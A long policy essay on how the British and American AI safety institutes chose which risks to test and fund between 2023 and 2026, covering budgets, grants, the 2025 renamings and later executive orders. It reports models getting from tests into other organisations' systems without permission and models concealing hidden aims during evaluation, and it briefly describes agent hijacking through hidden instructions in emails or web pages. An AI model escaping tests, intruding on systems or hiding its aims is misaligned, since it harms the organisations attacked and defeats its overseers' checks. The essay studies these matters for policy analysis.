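After 2024 the Americans published a series of assessments of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption, and also discusses censorship. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports how well that model did at hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. Of these topics, censorship comes closest to a societal harm, although NIST presented it partly as a risk to national security.

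The American institute also works on agent hijacking, which NIST calls a key area of focus. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that another person's agent will read. The agent then disobeys its user, as a misaligned one would, but because an attacker has tricked it. An institute can therefore do a great deal of research on disobedient agents while studying only misuse.

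### Tests that nobody outside can see

The public record covers only part of the testing. Until the Trends Report, the British institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests. In the United States, Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* cites NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. At the time of the announcement in May 2026, NIST had published results for only a handful of models.

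Secrecy probably makes misuse look like a smaller share of the work than it was. In both joint tests of 2024, the British institute withheld its biology findings but published its results on hacking and software. OpenAI has described joint work with both institutes on safeguards against biological misuse, where governments and companies have reasons to keep details private.

The institutes may also have unpublished results on the other risks. In November 2024 the UK AI Security Institute said that its tests covered "the impacts on society", but its main published exercises that year included no such test. A company might not want a government to report that its model lies, and the institute did not name the models in its results of May 2024 or in the Trends Report. However, it named GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so it does not always protect companies from embarrassment.

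ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST released the draft guidance on uplift 16 days later, so the halt was not complete, but that guidance covers how to run tests and does not replace published results.

### Why capability and misuse came first

Capability tests were efficient because a single test could inform both misuse and misalignment risks, as researchers had argued before Bletchley. The British institute applied this reasoning to its agent tests, which helps explain why hacking dominates the count. The reasoning explains much less about the chemistry and biology tests. Both institutes put a lot of work into biology, yet advice on recovering a virus in a laboratory is useful mainly to a person with a laboratory, so testing for it mainly informs misuse risk.

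The expertise of existing agencies better explains why the institutes tested for biological risks. When the American institute tested o1, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. The British institute also brought in government experts for its most sensitive tests. No agency had comparable experience with AI systems that deceive their operators.

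Propensity was also harder to measure. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that watching a model's behaviour can establish that it has a capability but not that it has no hidden aim, because a model that conceals its aim during a test behaves the same as one that never had it. They want testers to examine models' internal workings as well, but this usually requires more access than companies give outsiders, and they concede that the methods are still immature.

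That argument applies to proving that a model is safe, but testers can still catch a model misbehaving, as Apollo Research did in 2023. Another obstacle then was probably that agents were not competent enough to misbehave in interesting ways. In May 2024 no model the British institute tested could finish a software task that would take a person more than four hours. An agent that gets stuck after a few steps has little chance to cheat or attack a supplier. By mid-2025 the best models could complete over 40% of hour-long tasks, and the first post on propensity followed that November.

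Difficulty of measurement does not explain the lack of published work on bias. Seth and Sankarapu list bias among the properties that behavioural tests can establish, and the institute had already shown how to test for it using fictional teenagers. The institute also published seven posts on societal effects, more than on propensity, so it was not simply measuring whatever was easiest. Ease of measurement does seem to have influenced which societal effects it studied. Researchers can measure persuasion or flattery in a short experiment, and the institute's one post on work was a pilot study of productivity, not employment.

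The founding texts are a more likely reason why the British institute studied AI's effects on society at all. The British mandate gave the subject more weight than the American one did, and so did the British institute's published work. NIST's ARIA programme complicates the comparison, because the American institute could leave the subject to the colleagues running it.

Political wording about propensity had no visible effect for a long time. Ministers at Seoul named propensity as well as capability in their May 2024 statement, but the joint tests later that year covered no propensities, and the British institute published its first post on the subject 18 months after the statement. American leaders' broad language had even less effect on the tests. Harris had defined safety as the "full spectrum of AI risk", but seven months later her government's institute chose to begin with threats to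 national security.

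## Budgets, staff and research grants

An institute's budget is better evidence than its mandate of whether leaders meant what they said, because a minister can add a risk to a mandate without spending anything, but paying people to work on it takes money that others also want. Britain committed its first money six months before Sunak's speech at the Royal Society, and mainly for another purpose. The United States announced its institute in the week of Harris's speech, then started it with money taken from other research.

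### What the first £100 million was for

In April 2023 the UK government planned to invest the taskforce's £100 million in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement". Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. This money was in addition to about £900 million for a supercomputer and other research computing. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. They modelled the taskforce on Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce and wanted the country to become a "science and technology superpower by 2030".

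Safety was one part of this plan. Donelan promised that the taskforce would prioritise safe and reliable models because, she said, businesses and the public would not adopt AI they didn't trust. Nobody quoted in the announcement mentioned misuse, misalignment or loss of control. Ministers had first announced the taskforce in March, in an update of Britain's foreign and defence policy. That was before the extinction statement, the paper on model evaluation and Sunak's meeting with the heads of the three AI companies.

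The government then gradually changed the purpose of the money but not the amount. In June, Sunak gave Hogarth the job of building British leadership in what the UK government called "AI safety and development". In September, ministers still told Parliament that the money was helping the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI".

The taskforce gave up its work on public services and national capability when it became the institute in November, but the UK government still cited the whole £100 million as evidence that it was spending more on AI safety than any other country. Officials did not divide the sum between testing and the purposes they had announced in April, so the amount for safety could be much lower.

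### Britain's promise and what followed

In the founding paper, the government also promised to continue the taskforce's funding for 2024 to 2025 "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", provided the institute could show that it still needed that much. Officials did not state the amount. They also gave the institute priority access to publicly funded computing power, which is valuable for testing large models but does not appear in the institute's budget.

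DSIT, the science and technology department that runs the institute, allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, calling this "continued investment". In June 2025 the government settled its spending for the following years. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute would get £240 million of the £2 billion for a plan to expand Britain's use of AI. A new unit for building up the country's own AI industry would get up to £500 million.

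That October, DSIT (2025) divided the £240 million into £60 million a year until 2029/30, "to maintain current operations". The annual amount was 9% less than in 2025/26, before inflation. Over the same period, the department planned to more than double the budget of ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, from £184 million to £400 million a year. A Labour government thus roughly kept a Conservative promise, but did not increase funding for AI testing.

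HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026. If spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise its annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

The rest of the package gives a rough idea of which dangers ministers would pay to reduce:

- **Biological threats:** £165 million, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect them.
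- **Cyberattacks:** £130 million, divided between AI tools for defence and a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
- **Jobs:** £10 million a year to study how AI will change work and how the country should prepare.

Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the whole package at about £600 million and described it as largely for defence against health and security threats. Much of the money for biology and hacking will pay for using AI as a defence rather than for testing whether AI is dangerous. The list of security items did not mention misalignment or loss of control, although the institute can spend its share on either.

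### Ten million dollars in Washington

The American institute's first budget came out of money for NIST's existing research. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) reports that funding for NIST's laboratories fell from $890 million to $857 million in fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024), and that NIST could move up to $10 million of the reduced amount to the institute. Congress evidently provided no new money for testing frontier AI, though it increased the money passing through NIST to community projects from $62.5 million to more than $222 million in the same year.

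For fiscal 2025, the Biden administration requested an extra $47.7 million for NIST's work on AI, to invest in the institute and build on the executive order. Congress instead passed a full-year stopgap law that kept most accounts in this part of the budget at their 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. NIST (2026) reported laboratory funding of $857.2 million for both 2024 and 2025, so it did not receive the requested increase.

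For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including "up to $10,000,000" for the renamed institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Federal Budget IQ, which quotes the instruction, calculates that NIST's main research account got $492 million more than President Trump requested. But about $405 million of that account went to projects chosen by members of Congress, and funding for the laboratories fell slightly.

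The next request reversed the pattern. It would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratories by more than $100 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposed an increase for only one programme, AI. The reasons given were American dominance of the technology, hacking, chemical and biological threats, and the study of Chinese models. The administration was therefore prepared to more than double the budget for testing, although it did not use the language of 2023.

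Congress has not yet decided whether to agree. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passes, Congress must provide the money separately. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes 2027 funding levels as unsettled, with the current stopgap funding due to expire on 11 December.

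Supporters of the American institute have mostly appealed to national strength. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for full funding of NIST, the institute's parent agency, to maintain "the United States' edge" in AI. When the 2026 funding came through, the advocacy group ARI said lawmakers were "prioritizing American leadership on AI". ARI had earlier organised a letter to Congress requesting a larger NIST budget. Its two dozen signatories were advocacy groups, universities and companies from the AI industry, which the institute tests.

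### Similar speeches, unequal budgets

| Body and period | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce, announced April 2023 | £100 million | Initial funding for adoption, national capability and safety |
| US institute, fiscal 2024 | Up to $10 million | Money moved from other NIST research |
| EU AI Office, 2024 | About €46.5 million | Initial funding for a regulator |
| Canadian institute, 2024 budget | C$50 million | Five years |
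| UK institute, 2025/26 | £66 million | One year |
| US institute (CAISI), fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | One year; NIST's later budget documents give $11 million |
| UK institute, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | Plan of October 2025, before the extra £120 million |
| US institute (CAISI), fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Request, not yet approved |

At the exchange rate Reuters used in October 2026, £60 million is about $80 million, eight times what Congress allowed CAISI in fiscal 2026. The United States has a far larger economy and is home to most of the companies whose models the two institutes test. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy pay for some American testing from their own budgets, though the British institute also gets help from experts elsewhere in the government.

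Sunak's and Harris's messages were much more alike than their institutes' budgets. Harris left out loss of control, but I doubt that this reduced her institute's funding, because the Biden administration later asked for nearly five times the original $10 million and Congress turned the request down.

Differences between the two political systems explain the gap better. A British prime minister with a majority can normally count on Parliament to pass the budget, whereas an American president has to persuade a Congress with its own priorities. The gap opened only when the president's request reached Congress for approval.

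In Canada and the EU, too, funding was only loosely related to the dangers they named. Canada named misuse and systems that hinder human oversight, but its C$50 million comes to only C$10 million a year. The EU's larger sum had to fund an office that would enforce a law, so it is a poor measure of how much Europe wanted to spend on research into any particular risk.

### Where the grants went

Neither DSIT's plans nor NIST's budget presentation divides an institute's money by risk. Each gives the institute a single total, from which nobody can calculate what it spent on misuse or misalignment. Research grants are more revealing because each programme has a stated subject. Britain has published figures for three:

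| British grant programme | Total | Largest normal grant | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | About £4 million | £200,000 | What happens when critical services rely on AI |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £200,000 | Misuse and failures of critical systems |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million | £1 million | Misalignment and loss of control |

The systemic safety programme comes closest to addressing societal harm. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, contrasts it with the usual funding for research on individual models, since its projects examine AI in settings such as health care and energy grids. These projects cover only part of what Harris or the critics of Bletchley had in mind, because a blackout caused by a faulty AI controller is a different problem from a biased loan decision.

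Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* says the second programme covers areas "critical to the UK's national security". Ministers also said it would build public confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI. Donelan had made a similar argument in April 2023.

The Alignment Project is about three times the size of the other two grant programmes combined. Misalignment therefore has a much larger share of the grants than of the institute's published tests, which cover misuse far more. Grants suit misalignment research because nobody yet has a reliable way to test models for hidden aims. Outside researchers can spend years on the underlying theory, while the institute's own staff have to produce results on each new model.

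The UK's AI alignment project opened for applications on 30 July 2025. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Canada's AI safety institute, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud company AWS and Anthropic among its first backers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund awarded its first grants to 60 projects across eight countries and planned a second round.

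The Alignment Project describes its backers as a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropists, so its £27 million fund is only partly public money. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic offered computing power. Companies therefore help to pay for a programme led by the institute that tests their models, which is a potential conflict of interest. Their support also counts against the idea that companies wanted to keep governments away from misalignment.

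The UK government gave researchers and the public different reasons for the project. *The Alignment Project*, addressed to researchers, warned that future systems might operate in ways people cannot fully understand or control. The government told the public that solving alignment would remove the lack of trust holding back adoption and preserve Britain's "competitive edge". Ministers could therefore justify spending on misalignment as a way to remove an obstacle to sales, without pairing it with terrorism.

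### Staff and senior hires

Staff numbers are as hard to divide by type of risk as budgets are. NIST had 93 positions for all its AI work in 2026, including work outside CAISI, and asked for 34 more for 2027. It did not split these positions between people who study hacking and those who study deception.

Senior appointments partly indicate each institute's expertise. Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so misalignment had a senior advocate there from early on. The institute also had a senior lead for societal impacts, Summerfield.

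In April 2024 the American institute made Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, its head of AI safety. But the Department of Commerce described the job as testing frontier models for capabilities that might threaten national security. Because the job leaned towards misuse, a count of senior hires by field would overstate the institute's work on misalignment.

### Did bundling raise money for misalignment research?

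The dates do not fit a simple version of the claim that bundling raised this money. That claim requires that leaders won funds by talking about several dangers together, and that some of those funds reached misalignment research that could not have got them alone. The initial £100 million came before the speeches. The Alignment Project, which provided the largest identifiable sum for misalignment, came almost two years after them, when ministers had renamed the institute and were talking mainly about security and growth.

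Britain's early start explains its budget fairly well, because once a body has staff and a place in the budget, its supporters only have to argue against cutting it. Britain set a large budget in April 2023, and until October 2026 ministers of both parties mainly planned to maintain what already existed.

Britain's budget was probably large at first because ministers wanted prestige. In April they wanted a "science and technology superpower", and by June Sunak was boasting that no other government spent as much on AI safety. A government that wants to be first has little reason to keep raising its budget while its nearest rival spends an eighth as much, and Britain planned to hold its budget flat.

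Security incidents may have done more than speeches to end that freeze. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the October 2026 increase with incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, which had put pressure on governments to act. AISI's agents had also attacked real organisations that July. These incidents would have given a government reason to spend more even if it had never grouped misuse with misalignment.

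Grouping the two risks may still have helped misalignment research indirectly. In 2023, concern about both weapons and AI escaping human control brought security officials and alignment researchers together in Britain's institute. When the Alignment Project opened, Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", and he could by then make that case from inside government. If ministers had set up a body to deal only with terrorists and hackers, they would have had less reason to hire a chief scientist who would ask for such a fund. The American institute also hired an alignment researcher, but its budget of $10 million a year left little for grants.

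## What changed when the institutes were renamed in 2025

In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Both institutes continued under their new names, so each can be compared before and after its political leaders changed their language. British ministers dropped the institute's work on bias but kept its work on misalignment. The US Commerce Department left both societal harm and loss of control out of its institute's new list of tasks, though the institute had published very little on either under its old name.

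### Vance's speech in Paris

JD Vance, the US vice-president, spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about safety, the theme of the first summit. He made four main points:

- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard".
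- Excessive regulation could kill the industry.
- AI must stay free of "ideological bias" and must not become a tool of censorship.
- AI should create jobs.

None of the four concerned weapons, hacking or loss of control. The last two touched on societal harm, but Vance reversed the concerns of 2023. Sunak and Harris had worried about biased models and large amounts of false content, while Vance objected to governments that suppress opinions they consider misinformation. He also said that AI would "never replace human beings".

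The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* highlighted Vance's remark that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". But The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open Forward Looking AI Agenda* (2025) also quotes him as saying that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". His main complaint was about regulation, which he thought would protect established companies from newcomers. Neither institute could regulate anyone, so the speech left open whether the United States should keep testing models.

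The French hosts hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI industry, according to Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed Vance's "much-needed paradigm shift" away from the concerns of the British and South Korean summits. But the French had replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title before Vance arrived.

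### Britain's new name, three days later

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. He gave two reasons in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*: the name would match what most people expect such an institute to do, and businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. His examples of present danger were all misuse, such as state-sponsored hackers writing malicious code and fraudsters who stole $25 million by imitating bank officials on a video call.

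Kyle then said that the institute's scientists were not looking into freedom of speech and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Yet in the same speech, which dropped the word "safety", he called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" and said that it "must be avoided at all costs". This was stronger language than that of Sunak, the institute's founder, who had told people not to lose sleep over that risk.

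The UK government still warned about misalignment after renaming its institute, although the press release alone would suggest otherwise. The release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but left out loss of control. Ten days later, in a written statement to both Houses, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), Kyle warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and cited the scientific report that Bengio had led. He repeated the warning to the chair of the Commons science committee in *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025).

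The practical changes mostly concerned misuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's laboratory on frontier models' scientific skills that have both military and civilian uses. Kyle told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly. Britain would share the results with allies but not with the public.

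Kyle moved the issue of bias elsewhere in the department, to the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and to work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government had similarly argued for leaving bias to other forums.

### Had the institute always been about security?

Ministers played down the change. In the press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, still its chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start". The written statement described the new name as a better match for the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

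This is a roughly fair description of the published tests, since the institute's main exercises of 2024 covered hacking, chemistry, biology and autonomous agents. But it is wrong about the mandate, because the founding paper had listed bias and discrimination among the subjects for testing, as Sunak had promised. Staff had run bias tests for the Bletchley summit, but the institute had barely begun the promised work when Kyle cancelled it.

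The timing suggests that Vance's speech had some effect. He had complained about censorship three days before Kyle gave his assurance that the institute's scientists were not dealing with free speech. Free speech had not been one of the institute's subjects, so Kyle seems to have been responding to an accusation made elsewhere. But officials could hardly have set up a new team and a Home Office partnership in three days. More likely, the plan already existed and the lines about speech and bias were written with Washington in mind.

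### The British research list since then

On its website the AI Security Institute gives seven examples of its research areas, each with a question:

- **Cyber misuse:** how much AI can help with cyberattacks.
- **Safeguards:** how well current measures prevent misuse.
- **Alignment:** how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and how to improve this.
- **Control:** how people can oversee systems that are "somewhat misaligned".
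- **Autonomy:** how capable systems are of doing AI research, copying themselves, manipulating people and evading control.
- **Human influence:** how AI could change people's views and reduce their autonomy.
- **Societal resilience:** how society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI.

The first two areas concern misuse, the next three misalignment and loss of control, and the last two societal harm. Alignment has a clearer place here than in the founding paper. Separating alignment from control is also an improvement, because researchers working on control start by assuming that alignment has partly failed.

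The list is a rough guide. It leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which Kyle had put first, and crime, for which he had just created a team. The institute has worked on biology, so the items listed are only examples. Parts of the page are probably also out of date, because the sum it gives for grants is much smaller than the Alignment Project's fund alone.

Summerfield, who used to lead the institute's research on societal impacts, is now one of its two research directors, which is further evidence that it still takes societal harm seriously. But the kinds of harm it focuses on have changed. Its current list has no obvious place for a model that favours the children of affluent parents, though it would cover one that flatters its users or sways voters.

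It is less clear which department is in charge of the institute. According to its own website, it is part of the science department, but the UK government's publication *AI Security Institute* places it in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government.

### The American list of tasks

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American renaming on 3 June 2025. In his statement, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", but also that the renamed institute, CAISI, would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing the next day, called this "somewhat contradictory". The complaint was also odd because the institute had no power to regulate or censor anything.

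The department gave CAISI six tasks:

1. Write guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security.
3. Compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition.
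4. Look for weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior".
5. Work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office.
6. Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

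The tests in the second task were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Testers could already measure how much a model helps a hacker, but in mid-2025 loss of control was still a hypothesis, so an official could cite the word "demonstrable" to leave it out. The wording does not exclude it permanently, because at least the lesser forms of the risk became demonstrable once models had got out of tests and entered real organisations' systems without permission, as Anthropic had disclosed by September 2026.

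The fourth task comes closest to misalignment, because a model with a backdoor also behaves in ways its user did not intend. But the department was concerned with behaviour that a foreign developer or government had planted, so the task would not cover an American model that developed a hidden aim during training.

Readers can compare the lists with the original mandates. In the table, "dropped" means a subject no longer appears in the main texts. Some additions came months after the renaming.

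| Body and risk group | Dropped | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, misuse | None | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, safeguards | A criminal misuse team, for fraud and child sexual abuse among other crimes |
| Britain, loss of control | None | Tests of self-copying and of evading control | Alignment and control as named research areas |
| Britain, societal harm | Bias, discrimination, privacy | Manipulation and other effects on users | Resilience of critical sectors |
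| United States, misuse | Guidance on harassment and impersonation | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Foreign influence through adversaries' models |
| United States, loss of control | Tests for autonomous malicious behaviour and for models that create dangerous models | None | Standards for AI agents, from February 2026 |
| United States, societal harm | Tests of privacy, discrimination and free expression | None | None |

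The American entries under "dropped" were mostly commitments that had existed only on paper. Biden's memorandum had asked for the privacy and discrimination tests only "as appropriate", and the institute had published none. The testing it had actually been doing, mainly on hacking and biology, continued almost unchanged.

### Delhi and the network's new name

The international network of institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name in late 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes methods rather than dangers, as did the four priorities that members had agreed on in San Francisco a year earlier. Japan's and Singapore's mandates had never mentioned loss of control, so neither country had to drop it.

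At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the American delegation promoted AI adoption and national sovereignty, with a "rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Risk had little place in that message, but CAISI got a new job. It would lead an initiative to write standards that make different companies' AI agents secure and able to work together, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports Standards Financing to New Global Strategies*. Secure agents are harder for criminals to hijack, and depending on what the standards contain, they might also be easier for their owners to stop.

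In May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The old institute had signed such agreements only with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements were probably the high point of CAISI's role.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

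The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how officials would select the models. A classified set of tests would measure a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it counted as a "covered frontier model". Biden's 2023 order had used three examples to define a dangerous model: help with weapons, powerful cyberattacks and evasion of human control. Trump's order used only cyberattacks. It did not mention societal harm as a reason to examine a model, and it addressed loss of control only in that a model skilled at hacking might hack unasked.

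The order also moved the work away from CAISI. The National Security Agency leads the new tests and the arrangements for early access. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, appears in one of the nine tasks that the Congressional Research Service lists, where it is listed fourth of six bodies. The framework is confidential. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

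Control reappeared a few days after the order, in a presidential memorandum on the government's own use of AI for national security. It required the systems that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Military commanders need to be able to stop the systems they use, whatever they think of the Bletchley Declaration.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes this more cautious policy partly to three events. Advanced models had got around limits set by their developers. Anthropic had revealed that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding software flaws, an ability that could help criminals and hostile states. The Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Only the first event involves misalignment, and the quarrel was about who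 sets the rules.

### The accord of September 2026

Misuse and misalignment came together again on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
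2. An internal team verifies that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

This is close to the 2023 grouping. The first layer covers both a terrorist's use of a model and a model that breaks into computers unasked, and applies the same remedy to both. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as saying the purpose was to give people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend", which is almost a definition of alignment. Mascellino's account of the terms does not mention bias, privacy or jobs.

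In 2023, leaders who grouped misuse and misalignment risks together offered state testing as the remedy. In 2026, they left the checking to company staff, private auditors and boards, and CAISI has no role in any of the accord's four layers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but ABC News reported that by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

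CAISI had changed its name again by November. ABC News and Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) both call it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute is now acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

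### Did "security" drop risks or protect the work?

Critics of the new names think they marked a real change of purpose. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a move from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation, speed and competition. Seth and Sankarapu make a broader argument, treating both renamings and the summits' shift from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" as signs of a retreat from checking models for catastrophic risks before release, though they grant that each change had its own cause.

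The opposite view is that a name acceptable to the new leaders let the same people continue the same tests. In the United States, MacKenzie published a statement in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In Britain, Kyle and Hogarth said much the same. All of them had reasons to sound reassuring, so the lists of work are better evidence than the statements.

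Critics are right that Britain's institute did less work on bias and other societal harms after the renaming, though it did not stop entirely. They are wrong that it neglected misalignment. The institute named alignment as a research area, opened its largest grant programme for it five months after the renaming, and published its first post on models' propensities that November.

In the United States, the official texts changed much more than the tests. Lutnick's list omits loss of control and societal harm, as the critics would expect. The tests changed less because the institute was already concentrating on national security in 2024, under Biden and its old name. NIST has kept and enlarged the taskforce on national security testing that the institute set up that November. The defenders' case is weaker after mid-2026. By then, despite the new name, the center's reports were no longer public,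 and it had lost its director and its lead role in testing before release. It is unknown whether the Trump administration would have closed an "AI Safety Institute".

Part of the dispute arises because the British and American governments use the word "security" differently. Kyle counted loss of control as a security risk. The Congressional Research Service describes American policy as moving from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. An institute can therefore keep working on misalignment under the new name if "security" has the British meaning, but not if it has the American one.

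The word "safety" was no clearer. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI researchers were already using the word without its engineering meaning. Engineers who work on nuclear plants or aircraft first settle how much risk the public will accept, then test whether a design stays below that level. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of the method, suggested that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West find no such agreed limit for AI. The British institute had refused from the beginning to declare any system safe, so it had little safety work in this stricter sense to give up when it was renamed.

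### Other reasons for the changes

The change of government could explain the American case on its own. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He changed the government's priorities as well as its language, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

Britain is a better test of whether a change of government explains the renaming. Labour had been in power for seven months when Kyle changed the name. In an earlier ministerial statement published by UK Parliament, the government had promised binding requirements for companies developing the most powerful models, and a law to strengthen the role of the "AI Safety Institute". Taking office therefore did not by itself make ministers want a new name. Something changed in the winter of 2024 to 2025, and the most obvious explanation is Trump's return to the White House.

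Advances in the models explain much of what happened afterwards, including the British institute's later work on propensity. The accord's wording on unintended hacking follows a series of accidents at the companies that signed it, in which models broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got from a test onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. The administration had left loss of control off its list in June 2025, but it signed a text on alignment 15 months later, after such incidents had begun.
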